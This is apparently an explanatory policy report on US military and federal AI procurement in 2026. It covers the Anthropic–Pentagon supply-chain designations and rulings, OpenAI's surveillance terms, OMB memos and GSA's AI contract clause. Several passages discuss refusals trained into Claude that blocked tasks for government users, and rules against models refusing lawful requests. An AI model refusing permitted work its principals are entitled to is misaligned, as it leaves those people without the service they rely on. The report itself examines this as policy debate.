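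### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had made two designations, each under a different law. A Lawfare analysis of the dispute found only one earlier publicly reported use of either law, in September 2025. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

| | Defense statute | Government-wide statute |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
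| Whose interference counts as a risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Lin blocked the designation on 26 March | The court refused to suspend it on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2 to 1, 25 September |
| Latest known position | Government's appeal of the March order on hold for the D.C. Circuit's ruling | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

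Lin's March order also covered the president's directive and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. It left the department free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier by lawful means.

In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that section 3252 covers covert acts such as hidden malicious code, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly and "stubbornly" insisting on contract terms. The department had also skipped required steps. Its file did not discuss less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic. Department rules assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Lin found that the real motive was to punish Anthropic for publicly criticizing the government, which violated the First Amendment. She also found that eight civilian agencies had acted unlawfully in ending their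 use of Claude.

The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic, and it stopped arguing that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The department tests each new model and decides when to install it. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" of supplying a new version. Lin replied that any software vendor could do that.

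Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk. His main reasons concerned Claude. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, these had stopped it more than once from doing tasks for government users, and the dispute over the overseas operation left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. On free speech, he held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for its views on AI regulation. He also found that the department had given the company prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

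### Why the courts disagreed

The statutes' wording explains part of the difference. Section 4713 covers "any person", which is much broader than "an adversary", and it includes anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government drew the same distinction in early September, when it told the D.C. Circuit that Lin's ruling concerned a separate action and did not undermine the second designation.

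The judges also differed on what they treated as the restriction. Lin focused on the usage policy, which is only a promise by the customer. Katsas focused on refusals that Anthropic had trained into Claude, which affect what the military gets. Both descriptions are accurate. The department can test for refusals before it installs a model, but it cannot easily prove that no others remain. The real disagreement is whether an openly declared limit makes a hidden one more likely, and there is little evidence on it. Lin noted that the department had recorded no concern about Anthropic as a supply chain risk before the ultimatum.

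The statutes cannot explain why the courts' constitutional rulings differed, because both courts judged essentially the same conduct. Lin saw retaliation for speech, and the D.C. Circuit saw a company turned away for declining a term. Michael's memo supports both readings, because in it he complains of both restrictive terms and Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

In October Anthropic petitioned all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its reading even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive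 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

Until a court rules otherwise, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. The status of the July 2025 OT agreement is less clear. The Clearinghouse reports that the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government's lawyers told Lin that agencies had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts. Even so, in April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports described the National Security Agency deploying it.

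### OpenAI's terms, word by word

Hours after Hegseth's announcement on 27 February, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement with the department. The two sides had negotiated it in a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI published some of the agreement's language and amended it by 2 March.

The published terms permit "any lawful use" and then refer to existing law and policy on surveillance, autonomous weapons, intelligence oversight and the military's role in domestic policing. The amended surveillance clause forbids anyone to use the system "intentionally" for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". It opens with "Consistent with applicable laws" and names the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978.

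The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could confirm that the surveillance ban agrees with the law, or it could limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. Tillipman thinks the structure of the terms favors the second reading. If so, the clause adds little to what already binds the government. Anthropic had wanted the ban to also cover surveillance the law didn't address, which would usually include AI analysis of data the government has bought or already holds.

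Because the clause says "intentionally", the government would break it only if it meant to conduct domestic surveillance. The published language does not define "domestic surveillance", so officials could treat information on Americans that turns up during another task as incidental. AI widens this gap because a model asked about one person can assemble details on everyone connected to that person without anyone requesting it. Defining the term to include foreseeable by-products, or requiring their deletion, would close much of the gap.

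The clause covers "U.S. persons and nationals." In surveillance law a U.S. person is, roughly, a citizen or permanent resident, so a foreign student in Ohio would normally have no protection. An American living abroad might not either, depending on what "domestic" means.

OpenAI says the agreement refers to laws and policies "as they exist today." That would prevent the department from changing the agreement's limits by rewriting its own directive on autonomous weapons, which it can do at any time. But it would also preserve the directive's weak parts, including the power to waive senior reviews for urgent military need. It is uncertain whether a later court ruling on the Fourth Amendment would change the agreement's standard or only the law outside it. The public cannot check because OpenAI has not released the relevant wording.

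Four possible uses show how much depends on the reader:

| Use of the model | Words that matter | How the department could read them | How a critic could read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a file on every American who joined a protest | "domestic surveillance" | Barred, unless some law allows it | Barred |
| Study a foreign suspect's messages, and profile the Americans who replied | "intentionally" | Allowed, because the Americans were incidental | Barred, because the result was foreseeable |
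| Track phones in a US city with location data from a broker | "applicable laws" | Allowed, because the purchase was lawful | Barred, because it follows Americans |
| Watch a foreign student in Ohio | "U.S. persons" | Outside the clause | Outside the clause |

The department would usually be the first to interpret these words, and others might not see how the AI was used until much later. If OpenAI disagreed, it could object, use whatever dispute process the agreement contains, or leave, but probably only after the use had occurred, as with termination generally. OpenAI would also know what had happened to Anthropic when it decided how to respond.

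OpenAI also says the department has affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement. This is the easiest term to apply because it depends on who the user is, which is much simpler to establish than what the user intended.

### Cloud-only deployment and OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI relies more on its technical controls than on the wording. It says the system runs only in the cloud, that OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers that screen requests, and that its security-cleared staff stay involved. Running only in the cloud makes it hard to build the model into a drone that must work without a connection, but a connected system could still pick targets and pass them to a weapon.

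If these controls work as described, they could stop a forbidden use as it happens, which no contract clause can do. They would also give OpenAI more practical power to interrupt military use than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. Tillipman suggests that the department accepted OpenAI's approach because it removes the risk of a supplier disabling the system in the middle of an operation. That explanation fits the legal wording better than the safeguards, since the safeguards could let OpenAI interrupt use.

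The published terms do not settle what happens if a classifier blocks something lawful, though Hegseth's memo suggests the department would prevail. Altman has said he hopes good models will keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He told staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and he predicted that a competitor, probably xAI, would in effect offer to do whatever the department wanted. On his account, the safeguards last only while the government tolerates them, which makes them weak as negotiated terms.

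If, under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, refusals trained into Claude can support a finding of supply chain risk, the department could try the same argument against a classifier that another company controls. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which joined a brief supporting Anthropic, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk. A supplier might respond by telling the department exactly what its safeguards block, which would be useful, or by removing them.

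### What the public still cannot read

OpenAI has not released its full agreement, and it has called it an "agreement", a "contract" and a "deal" without identifying the legal type. The type determines whether standard rules on changes and disputes apply, but the redacted document that The Intercept obtained does not show which type it is.

Even less is public about Google and xAI, the other two companies in the July 2025 awards. The 180-day deadline for adding "any lawful use" language passed in July 2026. Hegseth's remark that no other vendor had raised Anthropic's concerns suggests that both companies accepted the clause or were willing to. But outsiders cannot compare the wording or see whether any supplier obtained an exception.

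To defend its designation of Anthropic in court, the government had to file its record, including three months of emails between Amodei and Michael, on a public docket. No audit or report to Congress had made comparable negotiations public.

### Levers inside the agreements and powers outside them

Anthropic's two usage bans lasted for about two years while the government bought and praised its models. They failed when the department made their removal a condition of further work. The dispute was over changing the terms, not a known breach, so the tools for dealing with a breach were of little use. The government's lawyers told Lin that Anthropic could bring a breach of contract claim, but refusing a supplier's terms for a new deployment is not a breach.

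The department could have taken the ordinary step of dropping Claude and buying from a competitor, with Anthropic's help. It argued that this would not have addressed Anthropic's role as a subcontractor in other companies' products. Lin answered that Michael had never raised that concern in his memo, and that existing subcontractor rules appeared to cover it.

The government used powers that no agreement had given it: a presidential order to every agency, two supply chain statutes, a ban on dealings with contractors that it later conceded was unlawful, and the threat of the Defense Production Act. Neither better drafting nor a FAR contract would have protected Anthropic from any of this. These measures still changed the bargaining, because a supplier deciding whether to insist on a limit must now consider its whole business with the government and its contractors, not just the value of one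 award.

Congress made little use of its formal role. Section 3252 required Hegseth to explain to several committees which milder measures he had considered. He sent six identical letters that omitted this explanation, and the committees did not ask for more.

Lin blocked the defense designation 17 days after Anthropic sued. But the other designation stayed in force, and the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide the case. When the court refused to suspend that designation, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology in wartime. The judges in both cases had to decide only whether the government could exclude a company that refused to allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, not whether the military should use AI for those purposes.

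Public pressure produced the fastest change to any term. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, users boycotted ChatGPT, and OpenAI rewrote its surveillance clause within three days. The pressure worked because OpenAI had published some of its terms and has a consumer product that people can stop using. A defense contractor with no published terms or consumer product would have felt much less pressure.

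## Can standard clauses fill the gap?

The Anthropic dispute grew out of a term that the Department of Defense wanted in every AI agreement. A government can also use standard terms to add safeguards. If the FAR does not supply terms for an OT agreement, officials can publish model AI clauses for negotiators to copy, or order negotiators to include certain terms.

A model clause has no effect until the parties put it in their agreement. An order from the White House or a department head binds officials, but the supplier has no obligation under it if the negotiators omit the term. A court would probably not add the missing term, because the *Christian* decision concerned mandatory regulations, not internal instructions. Congress can require a term by law, as it did with GAO's access to records.

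### What the budget office requires

The main federal instruction on AI terms is OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget known as M-25-22. It applies to contracts that agencies advertised on or after 30 September 2025, and to extensions of older contracts after that date. Agencies must include terms on several subjects:

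- **Data.** The supplier may never use an agency's non-public inputs, or the model's outputs, to train commercial or public AI without the agency's explicit consent.
- **Testing.** The agency must be able to evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter, using test data the supplier cannot see. The supplier must provide the access and time, and cannot forbid the agency to share the results internally.
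- **Intellectual property.** The contract must state what each side owns. Whatever the agency needs to operate and monitor the system must stay available for as long as necessary.
- **Lock-in.** The contract must reduce the cost of changing suppliers, for instance through portable data and models or rights to code produced during the work.

Terms like these would have helped the Army office that wanted to move its supply-planning model to a rival. But OMB lists subjects and leaves the wording to each agency, so a weak clause on portability could satisfy the memo. The memo encourages but does not require agencies to make suppliers meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or return to the old version if the new one falls short.

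The memo also sets no deadline for reporting incidents and does not direct agencies to secure a right to terminate. Omitting the termination right does little harm in a FAR contract, which already has a termination clause. But an agreements officer who copied the list into an OT agreement would get good testing terms and possibly no right to terminate.

### Whether the memo reaches OT agreements

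M-25-22 covers the Department of Defense but not the intelligence agencies, and it excludes AI bought as a component of a national security system. By statute, these systems include classified systems and those used to command forces, but not routine business applications, such as logistics, that would qualify only because a military mission depends on them. The memo might therefore cover the Army's supply-planning model on an unclassified network but not on a classified one.

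The memo does not mention OT agreements. It covers AI that agencies "acquired", which is broad enough to include AI bought through OT agreements, but its required terms apply to "contracts". An OT agreement is a contract in the ordinary legal sense, though the department could argue that a memo about federal acquisition means procurement contracts. The memo's exclusion for research would not resolve whether it applies, because the exclusion does not cover research meant to develop a particular AI application for the agency, and many prototypes fit that description.

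M-25-22 still appears to be in force. In May 2026 the Energy Department cited it as current guidance, alongside a newer memo on "unbiased" AI.

### The memo on "unbiased" AI

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025) supplements the earlier memo. It implements a July 2025 executive order that required agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Since 11 December 2025, every new solicitation or order for a large language model has had to include terms on both principles. The contract should make compliance with them a condition of payment, so that the agency can terminate for default if a supplier refuses to correct a violation.

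Suppliers must also provide their usage policy, a summary of the model's training, risks or test results, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. For riskier uses, an agency can ask for the hidden instructions that shape the model's answers, the kinds of output its filters block, and any changes a reseller has made. Documents an agency gets to check for political bias would also help it check safety. OMB advises against demanding model weights.

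The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. It refers to "procurement", so, as with M-25-22, it is doubtful that it applies to OT agreements. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable.

The Energy Department turned the memo into a contract clause. Its letter *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires contracting officers to insert the clause in contracts mainly for AI, and the clause binds subcontractors at every level. The department added safety measures of its own, including minimum accuracy levels, audit logs and notice of model updates. Its chief AI officer must agree in writing before a contract for a high-impact system is awarded. The letter does not yet apply to the contracts under which outside organizations manage the department's laboratories.

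### The General Services Administration's draft

On 6 March 2026, a week after Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic expired, GSA released a draft AI clause for the government-wide contracts it runs. It planned to add the clause to its main catalog of commercial suppliers that spring but postponed this after companies asked for more time to comment, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

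GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the nine-page draft, was much more specific than M-25-22. The government would own its prompts, the model's answers and any version of the model fine-tuned for it, while the supplier would keep the base model. The supplier could not train other models on government data and would have to provide tools for exporting it in a standard format. When a contract ended, the supplier would have to delete the data and the fine-tuned model, so an agency that wanted to keep either would have to act before then.

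The draft also covered gaps that an OT agreement can easily leave:

- The supplier would report a security incident within 72 hours, send daily updates, and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days.
- The government could run its own automated tests on the working system at any time and keep the questions secret.
- The supplier would give notice within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakened safety guardrails or made answers less accurate.
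- Agencies would get 30 days with a major new model before the old one disappeared, if reasonable effort by the supplier could achieve it.
- The government could suspend use until the supplier fixed performance problems.

An agreements officer could copy most of these into an OT agreement with little change.

### How the same draft would have removed safeguards

The draft also gave the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The clause would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms, so a ban on mass surveillance in a supplier's usage policy would not have applied where the surveillance was lawful.

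The draft did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights, so refusals trained into the model could have remained. But a supplier can switch off a classifier without changing the weights, so it would apparently have had to change any classifier that blocked a lawful request because of company policy. The supplier might then have had to notify the government of the weaker safety guardrails.

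The parties could have revised the licence and the refusal rule for a particular order, but only if the agency agreed. This exception is less important because the agency starts with the right it wants and the supplier has to bargain for any limit.

Some limit on refusals is defensible. A disaster agency should not lose access to a model in an emergency because a filter treats questions about toxic chemicals as suspicious. A narrower clause could require the supplier to list its restrictions, test them on the agency's real tasks and fix mistaken refusals within a set time. GSA's draft instead made the legality of the government's purpose the only test, so suppliers had no say over lawful but dangerous uses.

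President Trump went further for military and intelligence systems in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable an AI system the agencies depend on or prevent its use. Companies also may not materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

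The rule on changes is a safeguard because the Army could test each new version before it replaced the old one. The rule on disabling has greater drawbacks. Taken literally, it is hard to reconcile with a supplier hosting its own model, running classifiers that block requests, or keeping a right to withdraw. It could push the department toward holding its own copy of a model, without the supplier's monitoring and perhaps without its classifiers. The White House also told agencies to test systems rigorously and issue standard testing methods, but those duties apply to officials, and a supplier must cooperate only if its agreement requires it.

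The memorandum also directs agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Waivers can last up to a year.

Of these policies, the "any lawful use" memo and NSPM-11 most clearly apply to defense OT agreements, and both chiefly protect the government's freedom to use the model. The civilian policies have the most detailed terms on testing and data, but they either exempt national security systems or apply to ordinary contracts. Military negotiators therefore have firmer orders to remove a supplier's limits on use than to require an accuracy test.

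### What public comment changed

GSA revised the draft in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the revision dropped the sweeping licence and required that the supplier get written notice and a chance to fix a problem before termination for cause. It also protected trade secrets and intellectual property that the supplier already owned.

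Companies still objected to the June version, which placed duties on developers, operators and service providers throughout the supply chain, including some with no direct link to the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence but called these duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who may not know who is using their work. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. Large technology companies also objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the principles on bias (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

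GSA issued the clause at the end of September, after receiving more than 75 comments over the summer. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes several concessions. The clause now applies only when the government is buying AI, and its duties pass to subcontractors only if they handle government data. If GSA ends an order for cause, the supplier's liability for the cost of shutting down the system is capped at 25 percent of the order's value.

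The government kept its right to run automated tests and can now suspend a model "at any time", without waiting for a performance problem. Will's account of the final clause doesn't mention the licence for any lawful purpose or the ban on refusals. The clause still overrides conflicting supplier policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

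Most of the language on "unbiased" AI is also gone. Tillipman, who had criticized the requirement as unworkable, welcomed its removal (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that the phrase could mean very different things to different people. An agency that dislikes a model's answers could use the phrase to threaten the supplier, and the unrestricted right to suspend would make the threat credible.

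The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, a policy that departs from the agency's regulations pending formal rulemaking. GSA planned to add it to its commercial catalog on 6 November. The clause is meant for the GSA contract vehicles that Alston & Bird lists, such as the Federal Supply Schedule, so it does not automatically apply to a defense OT agreement. A military office ordering a chatbot through GSA could get the clause, but it would have to ask for each term if it bought the same chatbot under an OT agreement.

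| Lever | M-25-22, April 2025 | GSA draft, March 2026 | GSA final clause, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Documents for tracking performance, where appropriate | Documents on request; logs of staff access to government data | Documents on request, including some testing methods |
| Data | No training on non-public data without consent | Same ban; government owns inputs, outputs and custom models | Adds protection for usage records that reveal how the government works |
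| Testing | Regular tests with data the supplier cannot see | Government tests at any time | Government keeps the right to run automated tests |
| Incident reporting | No set deadline | 72 hours for security incidents; seven days for weaker safeguards | 72 hours for material breaches of the clause; seven days for weaker safeguards |
| Termination | No specific right; plan for handing over data at closeout | Suspension until problems are fixed | Suspension at any time; cap on shutdown costs after termination for cause |

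### Model clauses in Europe, Australia and Britain

Other governments have mostly preferred optional clauses. A group of procurement specialists, supported by the European Commission, has published a full set of clauses for AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter set for other systems. The full set turns the act's requirements, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, into duties the supplier owes the buyer. Buyers attach the clauses to a main contract, which still has to cover payment and liability.

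These clauses are voluntary, while the AI Act is binding. If a European city leaves a record-keeping clause out of its contract for a high-risk system, it can still rely on the act. A defense ministry often can't, because the act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The ministry could copy the clauses into its contracts, but it would then rely on the contract alone, much as the Pentagon does.

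Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has also published optional AI clauses, which cover both suppliers that use AI to provide a service and purchases of AI systems. It is unclear how often public buyers use the Australian or European clauses.

Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, created a "competitive flexible procedure" that lets a public body design its own competition. The body can hold demonstrations, negotiate and drop bidders in stages, as the US Army did in the Telesto case. British government guidance has also suggested optional questions for finding out whether bidders use AI.

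The flexibility is mainly in how the buyer chooses a supplier. The act adds a limited right to terminate to every public contract, for instance where the supplier later becomes subject to exclusion from public work. For contracts above £5 million, the buyer must normally set at least three performance indicators and publish them. None of these rules was written for AI, and an indicator could measure speed while ignoring safety. But the British approach fixes a few contract terms and gives buyers more freedom in running the competition, whereas section 4022 regulates entry into agreements and their approval but leaves almost every term open.

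### Would a required core bring back the burden?

The main objection to standard clauses in OT agreements is that they would recreate what the agreements were meant to avoid, since the FAR also grew one reasonable clause at a time. A startup building a $2 million prototype may have no compliance staff, and a clause written for chatbots would suit a drone's vision system poorly. The March 2025 software order bans guidance stricter than statute, which would also make it hard for a military service to add its own compulsory terms.

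The history of GSA's clause partly supports this objection. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, told Will that the final version had improved but could still hamper technology companies from selling to the government. Yet the reported complaints centered on ownership, ideology, open models and duties passed down the supply chain, rather than on testing or notice of changes. A short core could leave out the disputed parts:

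- The agency may test the system with its own data, before success is declared and after major updates.
- The supplier reports serious incidents, and any change that weakens safeguards, by a fixed deadline.
- The agency receives its own data, prompts and logs in a usable format.
- The government can suspend use at once, and can end the agreement with a transition period.
- The agency has the same access to relevant records as GAO.

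Repeated tests would take up a larger share of a small project's budget. Suppose each test takes the supplier $100,000 of staff time and computing, and the Army runs four over two years. The total of $400,000 is 0.2 percent of the $200 million supply-planning agreement but 20 percent of a $2 million prototype. A fair rule would require repeated tests only for large or dangerous projects. The other terms should cost much less, especially for a company that already accepts similar ones when it sells to civilian agencies.

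A core could even save time. Default wording would let the few experienced agreements officers concentrate on project-specific matters, such as the acceptable rate of fuel errors. It would also spread clauses that had worked, which GAO found agencies have been slow to do. The time saving is plausible but unmeasured, and it would disappear if every departure from the default needed several signatures.

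Core terms that rest on policy alone would be easy to change. GSA rewrote its clause twice in under seven months, and the department that orders negotiators to protect test access can later order them to give it up. Congress could instead require the core terms in section 4022, next to the GAO records clause, and leave the exact wording to the department. As with that clause, an official could waive a term by giving Congress the reasons before signing.

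Putting the core terms in statute would also make a bad term harder to remove, which is a reason to limit them to information, testing and exit and leave out permitted uses. A supplier could then still negotiate a ban on mass surveillance, and the government could still decline to buy from it, but they would not have to negotiate whether the Army may test the model it is paying for.

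## Can contract terms take the place of AI regulation?

A core of required testing and exit terms would improve the AI that the Department of Defense buys, but it would not affect developers that never sell to the government. Several legal scholars have still argued that government purchasing can achieve much of what regulation does. The military's AI agreements were a hard test of that claim in 2026, and the results support only a modest version of it. Contract terms can make one system safer for one job, often sooner than a law could, but they are much weaker at limiting what the government does with the system.

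### The case for governing through purchases

Coglianese and Lampmann (2021) point out in *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability* that agencies can start negotiating better terms immediately, without new legislation. Congress's recent record makes this attractive. Committees cleared 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By contrast, GSA took less than eight months to get its AI clause from a first draft to a version in force.

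An agency can also fit its contract terms to the job, as with the Army's test that its planning model never leaves a unit without medical supplies. Congress is unlikely to legislate on such a detail, and a national AI regulator would probably not know that it mattered.

A buyer can often get evidence more easily than a regulator can, because it can make disclosure a condition of the sale. A regulator needs statutory power to demand the same documents, and the company can contest the demand in court. *Procurement as AI Governance* (Ben Dor and Coglianese, 2021) describes a common problem in which officials have to justify an algorithm to a court or the public, but the company that built it claims trade secret protection. The paper recommends settling this before signing, by binding the contractor to make information available for oversight.

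Contract terms can take the place of regulation only if the company wants the sale. *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) describes cities that ask vendors to complete an AI FactSheet about their systems, but a large vendor can ignore a small city. *The Power of the Collective Purse* (Sharma and Adler, 2024) argues that local governments gain bargaining power when they act together, as they do in the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that share AI purchasing documents. The Pentagon is a far bigger customer, but a $200 million ceiling over two years is small compared with the income of a leading AI company, so the Pentagon cannot assume that a supplier will accept every term.

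Defense purchasing can also affect a system earlier than other checks do. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* contrasts procurement with weapons reviews, which assess whether forces may lawfully use a capability. A buyer can turn legal and policy aims into technical requirements while engineers are still designing the system. This argument applies better to a new drone than to a commercial chatbot, whose developer makes most design choices before the military becomes a customer.

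### Do purchasing standards spread to other customers?

The most ambitious claim for government purchasing is that it can improve AI products for everyone. A company that changes its model to satisfy the government may find it cheaper to sell the improved version to all its customers. Ben Dor and Coglianese suggest that good practice could spread through the industry this way. The law professor David Rubenstein, in a piece for the Yale Journal on Regulation, likewise argues that procurement law could be a "checkpoint and catalyst" for ethical use of algorithms.

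These are predictions about AI, but researchers have tested the idea on buildings. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) studied California cities that required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a private green-building certification. Private developers in those cities adopted LEED more often than developers in comparable cities without the rule. Local building professionals also invested more in learning it, which probably made it easier for private clients to meet the standard.

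AI agreements lack some of the features that helped LEED, which was a published standard that an outside body certified buildings against. A private customer cannot ask for the safety terms in an OT agreement it has never seen. Military versions can also be separate products, as Claude Gov was, so an improvement made for the Pentagon may not reach other customers. GSA's public AI clause is a better candidate, but it took effect only in October 2026, and no comparable study of an AI clause appears to exist.

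Many government AI contracts also contain few terms that could spread. The Federation of American Scientists analyzed thousands of state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and classified 77 percent of the provisions as standard boilerplate. Another 5.3 percent addressed transparency, 3.0 percent cybersecurity, and 2.4 percent fairness and accountability. These shares are a poor measure of how strong the terms are, since one good security clause may be enough. But some of the contracts run for a decade or more, so a gap can last a long time. Giulia Cusenza, in a paper for the Law and Technology Workshop (2025), examines whether state contracts deliver what scholars expect of procurement, and describes the question as largely overlooked.

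Many purchases also skip the stage where officials negotiate safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* describes city employees buying cheap AI tools with government purchasing cards, accepting donated ones and getting others through university partnerships. Vendors also add AI features to existing contracts without telling anyone. As a result, most guidance on responsible AI procurement does not apply to most of the AI that cities acquire. An OT agreement involves far more negotiation than a card purchase, but many of the safeguards written for ordinary contracts do not apply to it either.

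### The case against "regulation by contract"

Tillipman uses "regulation by contract" to describe how the United States now decides how its military may use AI, largely through agreements with individual companies. She accepts that this approach is flexible but calls it "profoundly inadequate". An agreement binds only those who sign it, and people outside the negotiation have no say in its terms and usually never see them. The parties can also rewrite it whenever they both want to, whereas a statute goes through public debate and tends to last.

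OpenAI's surveillance clause shows the strength and weakness of this flexibility. Under public pressure, the parties improved it within days, much faster than Congress could have acted, but they could weaken it just as quickly without announcing the change.

Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) similarly concludes that contract negotiators, not legislatures, are deciding whether AI may target people without human oversight or carry out mass surveillance. It adds that AI has no binding international rules, while nuclear technology, aviation and pathogen research all have them, however imperfect.

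Tillipman also objects that the government is cutting back the FAR while relying more on individual deals, so each default protection it removes leaves more to the negotiators. Waivers add to the problem. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy, warns that officials' authority to waive requirements is outpacing their capacity for oversight, because retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking the purchasing workforce. Congress also writes waivers into statutes, but it can require officials to explain each one, as it did for waivers of GAO's access to records.

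Some purchases also contain policy decisions that nobody recognizes as policy. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) gives the example of software that scores defendants' risk for sentencing. Women reoffend less often than men on average, so a tool that ignores gender tends to overstate women's risk. A tool that counts gender gives different scores to a man and a woman with the same record. The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis*, which summarizes the paper, says the state government did not clearly deliberate on whether to count gender and seems to have left the choice to the vendor.

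The same thing could happen in the Army's supply-planning project. When fuel is short, the model has to favor some units over others, and the supplier's staff might set those priorities when they pick the training examples. Rubenstein (2022), in *Retooling the Acquisition Gateway for Responsible AI*, notes that the government may not lawfully outsource inherently governmental functions, but he calls this limit fuzzy and forgiving, so it would rarely stop such a purchase.

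Rubenstein, like Mulligan and Bamberger, still supports using procurement to govern AI. All three want agencies to treat an AI purchase as a policy decision and reason about it publicly. Rubenstein's earlier *Acquiring Ethical AI* (2021) concludes that procurement law is necessary for solving the problems of algorithmic governance but cannot solve all of them.

### When the government's own conduct is the danger

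Most purchasing rules protect the public from the supplier. The government can require software to be accurate because, as the buyer, it wants accuracy too. In military and police work, the harm may come from what the buyer does with a product that works as intended. For example, an accurate face recognition system is more useful than an inaccurate one to a police force that wants to identify everyone at a protest.

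A term that limits the buyer usually has to come from the seller, which loses revenue if the buyer walks away. The seller may also be unable to see whether the buyer complies, as was the case for Anthropic with Claude Gov. The buyer has little reason to ask for limits on itself, especially when it is in a hurry. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* describes technology and government leaders pressing the military to adopt AI faster, despite the danger that relying on it could desensitize soldiers to killing.

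Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* notes that, without the rhetoric, the conflict looks like a procurement disagreement, in which the military decides what to buy and companies decide what to sell. This describes the sale fairly but leaves out the people monitored by a surveillance system, who are not parties to the agreement and cannot negotiate or enforce its terms.

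Defense Secretary Hegseth argued that the government, not a vendor, is responsible for deciding which military uses are lawful. His argument is stronger than his department's conduct suggests, because the government includes Congress. Tillipman starts from the opposite position but reaches a similar conclusion, that Congress and the courts should answer these questions. Some members of Congress have tried to do so, including Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act in June 2026 to limit autonomous weapons and AI surveillance, as UPI reported in *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI*.

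### Five questions to ask of any safeguard

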